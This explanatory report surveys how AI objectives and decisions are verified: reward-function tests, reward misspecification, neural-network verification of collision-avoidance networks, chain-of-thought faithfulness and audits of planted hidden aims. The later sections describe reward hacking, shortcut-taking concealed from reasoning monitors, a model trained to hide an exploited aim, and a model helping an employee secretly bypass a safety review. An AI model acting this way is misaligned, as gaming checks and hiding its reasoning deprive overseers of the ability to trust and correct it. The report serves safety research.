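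Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough for infinitely many environments with the same states and reward function, if the tester can build two special environments and see the robot's entire optimal policy in each.

The proofs assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks the best action for some reward function. They also assume that its answers are true. A robot that gave the expected answers and then acted on other preferences would pass. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular states, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might choose differently next time. Working out a trained model's objective is a separate problem.

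People often cannot write down their own reward function, so Brown and colleagues tried building the test from answers to questions such as which of two car journeys is better. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

### The best policy for the wrong objective

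If the objective is wrong, a proof that a policy is optimal certifies the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might earn 1 point for each unit of dirt it collects. In a room with ten units of dirt, it collects one unit per step and can empty its container onto the floor in one step. With γ = 0.9, cleaning the room once is worth about 6.5 points, but cleaning, emptying and cleaning again forever is worth about 9.5. A certificate would correctly show that the endless cycle is optimal. A guarantee that the robot's policy is within 0.18 points of optimal would even rule out cleaning the room once, which is what its owner wants. Russell and colleagues suggest rewarding a clean floor instead, but they add that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code.

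One reply is to add constraints that do not depend on the reward, by deleting forbidden actions from the model and certifying the best policy that remains. If the vacuum cleaner cannot empty its container onto the floor, its best policy is to clean the room once, even though its reward is still wrong. Dennis similarly recommends checking that an ethical agent respects basic safety and legal limits. But people have to think of each constraint, and the vacuum cleaner might still knock over a plant pot to get more dirt if nobody has forbidden it.

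The other reply is to make the robot uncertain about its objective. Brown and colleagues describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the same reward but only the human knows what it is. Suppose the vacuum cleaner assigns an 80% probability to its owner wanting it to collect dirt and 20% to the owner wanting a clean floor. Emptying the container gains 3 points if the owner wants dirt collected and loses 20 if the owner wants a clean floor, an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6. Asking first loses half a point, but the robot then empties the container only if the owner wants dirt collected. The average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.9, so the best policy is to ask.

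This works only if the robot is uncertain enough. If it gave the clean floor a 1% chance, emptying the container without asking would average 2.77 points, compared with 2.47 for asking. Brown and colleagues point out that these methods are meant to help the robot learn the human's values eventually, but provide no way to check whether it has. If the robot gives the owner's real objective zero probability, no answer can make it consider that objective, and its policy can still be provably optimal for the objectives it does consider.

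## Verifying decisions made by neural networks

The certificates and belief checks described so far depend on values, plans or beliefs that engineers can read. A trained neural network has no such record. Its decision rule is a set of a few hundred to more than a trillion numbers, called parameters, and engineers usually cannot tell what a single parameter contributes to a decision. But the network is a mathematical function, so engineers can prove facts about its outputs without understanding how it computes them.

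Such a fact usually has the form

for every input x in a region X, the output N(x) meets a stated condition.

A verifier takes a region of inputs and a condition on the network's output, and tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region or to find an input that violates it. For a collision-avoidance network, the region might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close by on the left, and the condition might be that the network advises a right turn. Tests cannot cover this region because it contains infinitely many inputs.

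### Bounds and cases

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two ReLU units and one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.75. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each unit separately:

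1. 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. For y to equal 1, the first unit must output 1, which requires x = 1, and the second must output 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. No value of x meets both conditions, but the bounds allow this combination because they treat the units separately, which is an over-approximation.

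Case splitting gives the exact range of y because the network becomes a plain linear formula in each case. When x is at most 0.5, both units output zero, so y = 0. When x is at least 0.5, both units pass on their inputs unchanged, so y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which runs from 0 to 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the requirement holds.

Most leading tools first use an intermediate method that bounds each unit by a straight line instead of a number. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is never more than x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is never less than x − 0.5. So y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the requirement without a split. The best lower limit from this method is −0.25, so proving that y is never negative still requires a split.

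The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. The formula above simplifies to y = ReLU(x − 0.5) because 2x − 1 is twice x − 0.5, and interval bounds give the exact range of this one-unit network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses a theorem that extends this idea to networks in general, but notes that building the easier network probably takes exponential work.

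### Why the cases multiply

A unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. Each undecided unit has two cases, so n undecided units can require 2ⁿ cases. The two units in the example switch at the same point, so only two of the four cases can occur. But if each unit depends on a different input, every combination can occur, and 300 undecided units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

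Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the problem is NP-complete by building logic puzzles out of ReLU units. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine many such clauses, and asking whether its output can reach a certain value is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly, so no known method verifies all ReLU networks quickly.

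Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the cases individually. After each split they recompute the bounds, which often determines the state of many other units, and they stop exploring a branch as soon as its bounds prove that the requirement holds there.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Its planned successor, ACAS X, uses advice computed in advance from a model of aircraft encounters. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers worried that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for the table, so they trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

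Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every encounter had gone well and the sample was fair, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about 2 in a million on the failure rate. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered every input in a region.

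The solver Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU unit temporarily have the wrong output, repairs it, and splits the unit into two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to decide all the others. On two of the networks, Reluplex solved eight simple test problems in 2 to 93 seconds each, while none of the five general-purpose solvers tested solved more than three within four hours.

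The table shows some of the requirements that Katz and colleagues then checked.

| Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
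| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | both proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3 hours |
| If a nearby intruder is closing in from the left, the network chooses "strong right" | proved for the 1 network checked | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | no answer for the 1 network checked | |
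| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement was too strict. The failure in the last row was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce. The developers planned to retrain that network.

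### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The tool combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors.

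The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools settled all 186 problems about them, most within a few seconds. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample to the requirement about strong turns that Reluplex could not settle. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

Many of the other problems concern robustness. If a network labels a photograph correctly, engineers want to prove that it gives the same label to every slightly altered version of the photograph. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on four kinds of network.

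| Network | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all with counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems allow changes to only a few pixels, so most of the network's units are probably fixed as active or inactive. The transformers are far smaller, but they multiply varying quantities together, and linear functions approximate those products badly. The transformer test also excludes the easiest images.

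The traffic-sign results show that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness. These networks recognise between 82% and 96% of German road signs, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness requirements.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. One classifier of small images was right on 83.5% of test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps was right on only 57%, with proofs for 35%.

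Verifiers are programs, and some gave wrong answers in the competition. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. A false proof on the transformer problems would also be hard to detect, because the test's designers had removed images with known counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the result when an output is very close to the limit. The organisers want every tool eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

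Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI system that did most of the work.

### A safe decision and a safe flight

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. But a network could meet this requirement by switching its advice between a strong right turn and a strong left turn every second. The aircraft's heading would never change by more than 3 degrees, so it could fly almost straight into the intruder even though every decision met the requirement.

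To rule this out, engineers have to model how the aircraft move. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues did so for the ACAS X table in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each advisory to climb or descend, they proved which starting positions and speeds keep the aircraft apart.

A simplified calculation illustrates such a region. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and must not come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If one immediately climbs at 25 feet per second, it needs 4 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advisory "climb" is therefore safe if the aircraft are at least 4 × 800 + 500 = 3,700 feet apart, but too late if they are only 2,000 feet apart.

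When Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with a version of the real table, they found cases where the table's advisory was not safe by their theorem. Such an advisory doesn't always lead to a collision, because the system can issue a better one soon afterwards. Even so, a network could reproduce the table perfectly and still give unsafe advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of proof to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

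### Following the whole loop

Reachability analysis checks a network that controls a machine. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs for that set, and uses a model of the machine's motion to bound the states at the next step. If it repeats this for 100 steps and none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the modelled system is safe for 100 steps.

Loose bounds can make the result useless, because the overestimate grows with each step. Suppose a drone starts between 0 and 1 metre too high, and a network corrects half of the error at each step. After one step, the drone is between 0 and 0.5 metres too high. Interval bounds that treat the error and the correction separately give a range of −0.5 to 1 metre, which is 1.5 times as wide as the starting range. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 58 metres wide, while the true range is about a millimetre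 wide. Tools such as CORA and NNV therefore use shapes that preserve the relationship between the state and the correction.

Another method removes the time limit with an inductive invariant, like the one in Lamport's proof about the buffer. Engineers look for a region that contains no forbidden state and that the machine cannot leave in one step. If the machine starts inside, it stays inside forever. For the drone, the states at most 1 metre from the right height form such a region. On harder problems, developers train a second network, called a certificate, to describe the region. They then join the controller, the certificate and the model of motion into one large network, so that they only have to check a single step instead of endless sequences of steps.

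The 2026 competition included 12 such networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six safe and finding counterexamples for the other six. Another test had 80 problems on the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool settled more than nine. The test's designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that approximation of the drone's motion.

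Cameras complicate the loop because no simple equation gives the image that a camera will record from a given position. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, researchers trained an image generator and joined it to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems about whether the network's output stays close to simple linear formulas, and in 59 cases it does. A reachability tool can then replace the network with these formulas and a margin for error. The results cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not apply in snow if it cannot produce snowy images.

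### Fixing a policy inside a probabilistic model

Engineers can avoid analysing the network's units if a Markov decision process describes its surroundings. Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* that fixing a policy settles every choice in the process. This leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for what happens next. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can then calculate the chance of reaching a bad state.

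Take the robot whose battery is charged, low or flat, and suppose that training has produced a network that always searches. The first search leaves the battery low, and each later one has a 50% chance of leaving it flat. If p is the probability that a low battery eventually goes flat, then

p = 0.5 + 0.5p,

so p = 1, and the robot is certain to strand itself. From a full charge, the chance that this happens within five steps is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. For a network that recharges whenever the battery is low, the probability is zero. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that such a check does not need the rewards, which matter only for training.

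The checker queries the network only once for each state, so the method works for networks of any size. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models. The tool describes each state to the model in words, reads an action from the reply, and explores only the states those actions can reach. It could verify the policies of several open models in grid-world tasks. These models generally performed worse than networks trained for the task, though newer models may do better.

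The policies in these studies are memoryless, so each action depends only on the current state. A real language-model agent also responds to the conversation so far. If a task has 1,000 states and the agent's choice depends on the last ten, the checker may have to consider 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ histories.

### How far this is from large language models

The largest open language models have a trillion parameters or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The transformers on which α,β-CROWN failed in 77 of 200 cases have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite early work on GPT-type models, but no tool in the competition comes close to verifying a modern language model.

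A small change to a photograph is easy to define because each pixel is a number, but a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. The competition's language test avoids this problem by using an existing language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. One task is to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Engineers define a box containing the lists of numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases, and the verifier checks that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

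Neither a counterexample nor a proof carries over directly to sentences. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside a box that passed verification. The proofs also cover only the classifier, not the far larger language model that produced the numbers.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats a model's output as a Markov chain in which each step adds a token (a word or part of a word). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible continuations of ten tokens. A checker that follows only the three most likely tokens at each step examines 59,049 (3¹⁰) of them. If those three tokens have a combined probability of 95% at every step, the continuations checked have a combined probability of about 60% (0.95¹⁰), and the result applies to only one prompt.

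### No formula for a good decision

A verifier needs a requirement to check, so faster verifiers would not solve the whole problem. The developers of ACAS Xu could write requirements because the inputs are quantities such as distance and angle, so "an intruder directly ahead" corresponds to a range of numbers. They also had a table to compare the networks with. People often train a neural network because they have neither a table nor a rule for the task.

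Leahy and colleagues observe that it is very difficult to write requirements that capture what people find obviously reasonable in a situation. Even written rules can conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, give an example from Singapore, where one driving handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked on a narrow road with such a line, nobody can pass it without breaking one of the rules. A formula that requires both would keep an autonomous car waiting behind it indefinitely, which most human drivers would not consider a good decision.

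A language-model agent faces much less clearly defined choices. Suppose someone asks it to free up space on a shared drive. Whether it should delete a file depends on whether anyone still needs it, and the agent's input may not include that information. If it doesn't, no formula over the input and output can separate good deletions from bad ones. Engineers can still state narrower requirements, such as "never delete a file without confirmation", and enforce some of them with a separate program that blocks forbidden actions, even if the network itself is unverified.

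## Finding out what a language model is trying to do

Engineers can look up a BDI agent's beliefs and intentions because the program stores them as data. A language model doesn't store its aims this way, so researchers have to infer them from the reasoning it writes before answering, the numbers inside the network as it runs, or its choices across many situations.

A language model's written reasoning is good evidence of its aims only if it describes the process that led to the answer. The model's internal numbers help only if researchers have worked out what they represent and the model uses them. Its past choices are a guide to future ones only if its aims stay the same in untested situations.

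### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model clearing a shared drive might write "nobody has opened this folder for two years, so I can delete it", and then delete the folder for some other reason. A chain of thought therefore differs from the similar-looking record of a BDI agent's beliefs, which the agent's program consults to select actions.

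Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful and a test for each.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
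| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not describe that computation | Alter or remove steps, and see whether the answer gets worse as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Paraphrase the reasoning, and see whether the model does worse |

The hint test is the most common way to check whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question, but switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. The professor's opinion caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found rates below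 20% for reasoning models.

The answer users see can differ from the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used the same data to examine 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%.

Planted hints are artificial, and capable models may learn to ignore them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

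(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, it removes 0.08 / 0.30 of the errors, for a score of about 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

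However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle cannot have been the whole reason.

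### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

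*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and did not mention 11 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, it took 126 at the end and did not mention about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have increased about fourfold, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the model by its vocabulary would have thought it had improved a lot, when its behaviour had got worse.

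This was one small run, and the model was never used in a product. But in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control the content of their reasoning. Better initial training and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect,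 but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Some language models are already becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra this way, compared with earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked similar properties in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. However, Anthropic's own tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

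Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would establish less than the proofs about BDI agents, because it describes a single run, while the model checker AJPF tries every combination of inputs that an agent might receive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. One explanation therefore may not even show what the model will do the next time it receives that input.

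### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers and look for patterns that correspond to ideas such as "this statement is false" or "I am being tested".

The simplest tool is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes

s = w · h + b,

which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results together and then adds a constant b. To build a probe for lying, researchers record activations while a model makes true statements and while it lies. They then choose w and b so that s is positive for the lies and negative for the true statements. If the probe also classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about whether the model is lying.

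Even if a probe can read information from a model's activations, the model may not use it. Suppose a network has two activations, and its output depends only on the first. If the two are equal in every example researchers have collected, a probe that reads only the second will still predict the output perfectly.

A causal intervention can detect this mistake. Researchers change the second activation, leave the first alone, and observe that the output stays the same. In a real model, they might add a multiple of w to the activations (steering) or copy activations from one run into another (activation patching). For the model that clears a shared drive, they could record one run with a backup of a file and one without. If copying some activations from the first run into the second makes the model delete the file, those activations influence its decision. They may represent the backup, or something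 else that differs between the two runs.

Researchers can also intervene in a model's written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether the rest follows from them. Its results indicate that the reasoning's influence depends on the task's difficulty. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model from different points in its reasoning and compares the resulting answers. This comparison can locate where a hint takes effect, even if the model never mentions the hint.

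An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe, but only about the runs that researchers try. It may also push the activations into combinations that never occur in normal use. To prove that a model never acts on a harmful aim, engineers would have to identify every pattern of activations that could represent that aim and show that none of them affects the output for any input. Nobody has a complete list of these patterns, and existing neural-network verifiers are far from able to prove that they have no effect in a large language model.

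### Looking for an aim that someone has planted

Researchers usually do not know a model's true aims, so they cannot check whether their methods for finding those aims work. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one group train a model to have a hidden aim, which a second group then tries to find without being told what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The model learned about supposed flaws in these programs and exploited them, even when this made its answers worse for users. It also learned not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

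Three of the four attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, even if all the teams had had the same access. The training data also contained descriptions of the flaws, so the teams that could search it had clues that might not exist for an aim that arose by accident.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach to 56 models with different hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with various sets of tools. Reading activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read replies, especially those that use other models to produce a wide variety of prompts. In the Anthropic game, by contrast, the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's internals.

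The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and further training models not to confess made them harder to audit. An auditor's success rate on planted aims is therefore an unreliable estimate of its success rate on unplanted aims.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this difference directly. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary models and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent could read the conversation and, in some trials, use one of three tools that translate activations into words. All three had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions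 here.

The tools' output often included the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely an explanation of how the two were connected. In one tool's output, a judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent intervene on activations, because it could then have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on these three reading tools, but not against interventions.

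### Inferring aims from choices

Researchers can avoid interpreting text or activations by looking only at what a model does. But different aims can lead to the same choices.

A coding agent that always submits programs that pass their tests may be trying to write correct programs, or only to pass the tests. If the tests catch every error, both aims lead to the same behaviour, so observing the agent on more such tests cannot show which aim it has. The same problem arises in a Markov decision process, where doubling every reward leaves the best policies unchanged. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so at least one reward function fits any behaviour.

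Experiments are more informative if they make the possible aims conflict. Researchers could give the coding agent a task whose tests contain a mistake, so that a correct program fails. An agent trying to pass the tests will copy the mistake, while one trying to write a correct program will report it or accept the failure. Swapping the men and women in GPT-5.2's dilemma also made two possible aims conflict. Avoiding action and a preference about who survives had led to the same choice in the first version, but led to different choices after the swap.

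Karvonen and colleagues automate this kind of experiment. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a second AI model picks out unexpected behaviour. The system then tries 5 to 15 edits of the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars, so researchers can run thousands.

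Researchers need some idea of which aims they are trying to tell apart. An agent might write correct programs whenever it thinks someone will check them and otherwise only try to pass the tests. To detect this, researchers need a test that the agent does not recognise as one.

Another question is how strongly a model pursues any aim. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. They first tested each model on small subtasks to find out what it could do, and then compared its performance on a whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. In a simple version of this calculation, suppose random actions would score 20, full use of the model's abilities would score 80, and the model scores 65. Its goal-directedness is then

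(65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 75%.

The tasks involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. A model's score was fairly consistent from task to task, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a real property of a model. Newer models work on much longer tasks, so they may score higher. But a high score shows only that a model pursues the goal it is given. Even a model that did so fully in every test could have another aim that the tests never reveal.

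### Whether partial evidence is enough

Many safety researchers think that imperfect evidence about aims is already worth using. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that reading a model's reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as will every other known method of oversight, and recommends using it alongside those methods. Davies and Bearman give the example of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

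Developers also use such evidence to argue that a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has a section headed "Lack of Consistent Dangerous Goals", supported by an audit of the model's behaviour. The report separately argues that the model is poor at deception on complex tasks, so the case for safety does not depend entirely on knowing the model's aims.

One objection is that a model may have no stable aims to find. In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy. In a more serious case, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, which the researchers traced to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". The researchers picked these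 examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how common such effects are. But if one phrase can change a model's behaviour this much, a description of its aims in one setting may be wrong in another.

Anthropic claims only that the model lacks *consistent* dangerous goals, so unstable aims would not undermine the claim. A model whose aims change with the wording of a prompt would probably struggle to carry out a harmful plan over many separate conversations. It could still do serious harm in a single conversation, and an audit of its general aims would be a poor way to predict when.

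The other objection is that a model may have a stable aim that it rarely acts on. Suppose a model acts on a harmful aim in response to one prompt in 10 million. An audit that tried 100,000 ordinary prompts would have only about a 1% chance of seeing this. If people sent the model a billion prompts a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing prompts they suspect will set the behaviour off, but only if they guess correctly.

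A clean audit, like a clean test record, should reassure people mainly to the extent that it was likely to find a real problem. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a hidden harmful aim, and their audit never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that probability to about 2.7% if the audit would detect such an aim 75% of the time, but only to about 9% if it would detect one 10% of the time. Auditing games can provide this detection rate for planted aims, but nobody yet has a reliable estimate for aims that arise by accident during training.
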